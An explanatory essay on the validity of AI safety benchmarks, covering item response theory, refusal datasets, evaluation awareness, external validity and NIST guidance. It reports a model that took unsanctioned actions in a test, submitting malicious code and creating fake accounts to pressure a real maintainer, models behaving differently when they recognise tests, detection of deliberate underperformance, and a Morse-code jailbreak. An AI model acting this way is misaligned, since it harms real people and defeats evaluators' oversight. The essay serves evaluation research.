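Comparing whole benchmarks cannot show whether the items within each one belong together. Item response theory addresses this by modelling every answer. In its simplest form, the chance that a model passes an item is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty. Researchers estimate the two together, as Keller and colleagues did. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. More complex versions let some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, or allow for lucky guesses.

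According to the blog post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026), José Hernández-Orallo argued in 2017 that AI evaluation should use methods from psychology to measure abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. A task score describes only performance on that task, but a sound estimate of an ability should also help predict performance on other tasks that require it.

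Their study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks. A single trait explained 47% of the differences between models' abilities, while three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. This is evidence against a single "safety" ability, but the names may not fully describe the traits, because some of the grouping may come from the scoring, as Desai and colleagues' results on format would suggest. Language models judged all four benchmarks in the refusal group, while string matching scored both benchmarks in the contextual harm group.

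Even refusal may not be a single trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited four refusal datasets on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. On three of them, models passed 92% to 94% of items on average, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, the pass rate was 67%. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, requests with a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

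Stewart and colleagues used results from 81 AI models on 398 items. They fitted each statistical model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the rest. They measured error by log-loss, the average of $-\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the actual outcome. Predicting the 67% pass rate every time would give a log-loss of about 0.63. The best single-trait model had a log-loss of 0.322, and a model with one trait for each of the three types of request had 0.258. One trait therefore explains a lot, but using three raised the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 72% to 77%.

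Copyright items differed most from the others. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a song's lyrics depends mostly on whether the model memorised them, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Ai2 also found that these items were much less aligned with safety than the rest of HarmBench. Combining request types into one score can also distort comparisons between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic models with equal estimated refusal ability differed on 13 items when a single score was used, but on only one when each type of request had its own score.

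The case for splitting the remaining items is weaker. Without the copyright items, a two-trait model had a log-loss of 0.278, compared with 0.293 for a one-trait model. But the same type of one-trait model had done poorly on the full set, with a log-loss of 0.470 compared with 0.330 for an even simpler one, so a better one-trait model might narrow the gap.

The audit has other limits. The 81 models were a convenience sample, and many came from the same few developers. Two language models judged the responses, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a failure unless both gave it a perfect safety score. They did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring, so their result applies to HELM's version. The audit also does not settle how many traits there are, since seven traits predicted about as well as three. The most useful step for someone reading a HarmBench score is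 to ask for the copyright results separately.

### Risks that the benchmarks miss

None of these checks can reveal a risk that every benchmark leaves out. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks. In 68%, the model received a single message and gave a single reply, which cannot show how it behaves as a conversation develops or over a long task. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand.

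Yu and colleagues also found that 79% rely mainly on pass rates, which ignore how often a type of request occurs and how much harm a failure would do. Their data on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, show why frequency matters. The model refused 80.6% of test requests about violence or extremism and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but these categories made up 0.79% and 5.93% of requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Multiplying each share by the rate of non-refusal suggests that unrefused requests for sexual content are more common, at about 0.90% of all requests, compared with 0.15% for violence. This calculation assumes that models refuse real requests as often as test requests, and it leaves out severity. Yu and colleagues' table has the two categories in the opposite order, but its results do not match the inputs it lists.

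### When models recognise the test

A safety test is useful only if a model's behaviour in the test predicts its behaviour elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested, may behave differently in the test than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and related behaviour, encountered this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*.

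Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is weak evidence of alignment. Suppose a well-aligned model behaves well in 99% of tests, and a badly aligned one does so in 95% of the tests it recognises. Good behaviour is then only 1.04 times as likely from the well-aligned model, so it barely helps an evaluator distinguish the two. If the badly aligned model behaved well in only half of the tests it did not recognise, the ratio for those tests would be about 2, and an evaluator could soon distinguish the models by repeating them. Apollo's finding is evidence that its tests could not settle whether Opus 4.6 was misaligned, not evidence that it was.

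How often a model mentions being tested is an imperfect measure of its awareness. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on this measure (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*), but added that other analyses suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the model's sabotage risk and recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and based its confidence partly on the model's record in public use.

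Response patterns may offer some help because, under item response theory, a model is unlikely to fail easy items but pass hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this to catch at least 80% of runs in which they had instructed a model to change its behaviour on selected items, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. If 5 models in 100 changed their behaviour in this way, the check would flag about 4 of them and 9 or 10 of the others, so a flag is a reason to investigate further. The researchers expect models that learned this behaviour in training to be harder to catch than models instructed to do it.

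A model that believes it is being tested does not always behave better. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

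Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. The original incident supports this advice because the people Mythos 5 targeted were real.

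Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The replays cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to a setting that the models believed was real. Comparing only the runs in which no model mentioned a test would help somewhat, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

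More realistic tests would give stronger evidence. In earlier work on whether models sabotage AI research, UK AISI built a tool that made its tests look more like real use. When it ran real tasks through the tool, models could not reliably tell them from the original deployment records. UK AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, but the models could still recognise the safety scenarios to some extent.

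## Checking what a score says about real use, and what official guidance asks

External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the test. Scores can fall even on new items of the same kind.

### New items of the same kind

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test set than on the original, but their ranking barely changed.

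The models probably lost accuracy because the new photographs were a little harder, not because years of tuning had fitted them to the old test set. If tuning were the cause, the newest and best models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others. When Recht and colleagues kept only the photographs that crowdworkers most often matched to the label, scores were slightly higher than on the old test set. A small choice in selecting photographs therefore changed every model's accuracy without changing their order much.

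The computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes more broadly from results like these that a benchmark's rankings can be sound even when its scores are not. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In 2012 a neural network easily beat other methods on ImageNet, which set off the boom in deep learning. Only the ranking had to be right for researchers to conclude that the network was better.

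A ranking does not show whether the best model is good enough for a job, or whether the worst is safe enough to release. It also may not hold on a different task. Mizrahi and colleagues found that even paraphrasing the questions changed how language models ranked.

### Tests built for people

A bar exam score is informative about a person because people who can answer the questions tend to have other skills that lawyers need. The same link may not hold for a language model. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in a 2023 essay for AI Snake Oil, after OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the bar exam.

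Their argument applies even if no exam questions leaked into the training data. Exam questions resemble one another more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of old ones can answer new ones with shallower reasoning than a person would need. A lawyer working out the consequences of a new ruling has few past examples to draw on. Bar exams also reward knowledge of the subject, which is language models' greatest strength, over practical skill.

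OpenAI based GPT-4's bar exam percentile on a comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed in July. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, put GPT-4 closer to the 60th percentile among first-time takers and around the 40th on the essays alone, according to Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*. Changing the comparison group lowered the percentile even though GPT-4's answers stayed the same. Martínez added that candidates only need to pass, so many stop preparing well before they reach their best. The percentile therefore partly reflects how much people prepared.

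Psychological tests have caused a similar dispute. In one test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what someone who has read only the label thinks is inside. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 could solve such tasks. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that the person thought it held chocolate. Kosinski later added matched controls, including open containers, and GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. The controls make it less likely that the model relied on a simple shortcut, but they don't show that it would track beliefs in a long conversation.

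The essay's account of what models can do is out of date. GPT-4 failed easy coding problems it had not seen before, whereas current models solve many research-level physics questions. The argument about inference still applies, because a more capable model's exam score can also overstate how well it would do the job. Evidence linking models' exam scores to the quality of their legal work would answer the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to go further and study professionals who use AI tools in their work.

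### Comparing scores with work

In software, benchmark scores can be compared directly with real use, because a project's maintainers can judge whether they would accept a model's code. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and they would have rejected roughly half. Passing shows that code behaves as the tests require, but maintainers also care about its quality and whether it breaks something else. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their code after a review, so METR did not treat the rejections as proof that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

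An average score also doesn't show how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose two agents each complete 70% of attempts on a set of ten tasks. The first always completes the same seven, so a company can give the remaining three to people. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt, so it would complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that measures this difference. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs of each task. They also reworded instructions, introduced technical faults, and checked whether agents could tell which tasks they would get wrong. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved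 only slightly. They conclude that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but not for working alone.

The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used only a few benchmarks. One was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Its answer key marked some correct answers wrong, which made some agents that were sure of those answers look overconfident. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. The study measured reliability on benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well its results predict failures in a real customer service department.

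Data from real use can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Microsoft executive's report that 40% of the code checked in by users of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was AI-generated and unmodified. If most of that was routine code that programmers would otherwise have copied and pasted, the tool saved them little time. Comparing how long similar projects take with and without the tool would provide better evidence.

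### When a test understates ability

A model can also do better in use than in the test. Elicitation means the prompts, tools and extra training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, and weak elicitation produces a low score. On GSM8K, for example, Cobbe and colleagues' model scored far lower when they trained it to answer without writing out its working. Someone who saw only that score would have underestimated what the model could learn to do.

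The same thing can happen when the prompt is unsuitable, the limit on reasoning is low, safeguards make the model refuse, or a provider runs a degraded version of the model. A failed attempt therefore shows that the model did not succeed under those conditions, but it is much weaker evidence of what a determined user could get from it.

Trying harder to elicit a model's best performance can also inflate its score. If evaluators try 50 prompts and report the best score on the same items, some of the gain will be luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* calls failing to keep separate items for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for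 the reported result.

Following this advice makes scores less precise. On a 500-item benchmark, scoring only 20% leaves 100 items, which raises the standard error of an 80% score, as an estimate for similar items, from 1.8 to 4 percentage points. The network's document does say that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items matters more. For a small benchmark, evaluators may do better to tune on a different set of similar questions.

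### What NIST asks of evaluators

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist. Four items in the measurement part of the *AI RMF Core* (NIST, 2023) relate most directly to validity.

| Item | What NIST asks for | What the evaluator must decide |
|---|---|---|
| MEASURE 1.1 | Metrics for the identified risks, starting with the most significant, and a record of risks that will not or cannot be measured | Which risks matter most and which metrics suit them |
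| MEASURE 2.3 | Evidence of performance in conditions similar to deployment | How similar the conditions must be |
| MEASURE 2.5 | A demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far results generalise | How much evidence is enough |
| MEASURE 2.13 | An evaluation of whether the metrics and testing processes are effective | What makes a metric effective |

MEASURE 2.5 requires the AI system to be valid, meaning suited to its intended use, and MEASURE 2.13 is about the measurements themselves. A system can do well on a measurement and still not suit its use. For example, a hiring tool might perform well on a test of "hireability" that does little to predict who would do the job well.

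In NIST's online companion to the framework, *Measure* addresses this problem more directly. For MEASURE 2.5, it warns about stand-ins for things that nobody can observe, such as honesty or the propensity to commit a crime, and asks teams to show that the stand-in measures the intended concept. It also suggests documenting how they will assess construct validity, external validity and internal validity (that other factors do not explain the result). For MEASURE 2.3, it suggests recording how the test setting differs from the place of deployment.

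An organisation could follow all four items and still rely on a weak benchmark, because none of them sets a minimum standard of evidence. That flexibility is reasonable in a framework meant to cover everything from medical software to chatbots. The most useful product for someone reading a score is the documentation, particularly the list of unmeasured risks, but the four items do not include publishing it.

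NIST has since started on more specific guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run tests, and report results. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it includes external validity among its principles for designing a test and asks evaluators to qualify their claims. They want NIST to add reliability as a separate objective. The international network's July 2026 document still links to the initial public draft.

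Two other drafts deal more directly with real use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, including the system's real-world impact. Comments on it closed on 6 October. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened on 24 November and close on 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is how much better people do a task with a system than without it.

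### International guidance

The international network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its document is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it covers construct validity in more depth than NIST's framework. The network advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, then define the construct and state what the definition leaves out. They should also record whether a benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some outcome of interest.

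The document warns that automation can distort the choice of construct, because evaluators may favour whatever a machine can score. For example, a test of legal skill might come to rely on multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. The network asks evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate scoring, and to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

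However, the document explains only how to produce a sound capability score, not what a company or government should conclude from it. It also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of uplift, though these are the basis for many safety claims. The International Network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, a list that does not include construct validity.

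The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), to which more than 100 researchers and officials contributed, sets priorities for research on AI safety. It has a section on metrology, the science of measurement, and says that existing benchmarks and audits often have weak internal, external and construct validity. It gives deception and a tendency to seek power as examples of constructs that are hard to measure. The 2026 edition drops the separate section and the explicit list of three weaknesses. It covers measurement under system evaluations, with more emphasis on the gap between test results and real-world performance and on models that recognise tests.

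### Whether better measurement can rule out a danger

Apollo Research called for a "science of evals" in 2024, arguing that the field needed more rigorous methods before high-stakes decisions could depend on its results. NIST researchers Keller, Steed and Bergman have since set out some of the open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, including how evaluators can establish construct validity and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, treats evaluation as inferring a model's abilities from its answers.

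Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued in 2024 that success on an evaluation proves a model has at least a certain level of ability, but that current methods cannot establish that it has no more. The *Singapore Consensus* likewise says that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It cites a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after the model's release.

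Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose a model fails at a dangerous task in all 60 attempts. If its true success rate were 1%, it would still fail all 60 about 55% of the time, and a person who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. More failed attempts can lower the plausible success rate, but only for prompts and tools like those the evaluators used. Nobody has a complete list of the methods an attacker might try, so evaluators cannot draw a fair sample of them.

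Better measurement would still help, because it can show how much effort went into finding a capability and how often similar effort has missed one. The *Singapore Consensus* expects more precise measurement to reduce the need for large safety margins. That is plausible for risks that evaluators can define and sample. But when a danger depends on an attacker finding an unusual method, a developer needs safeguards that work even if the test missed that method.
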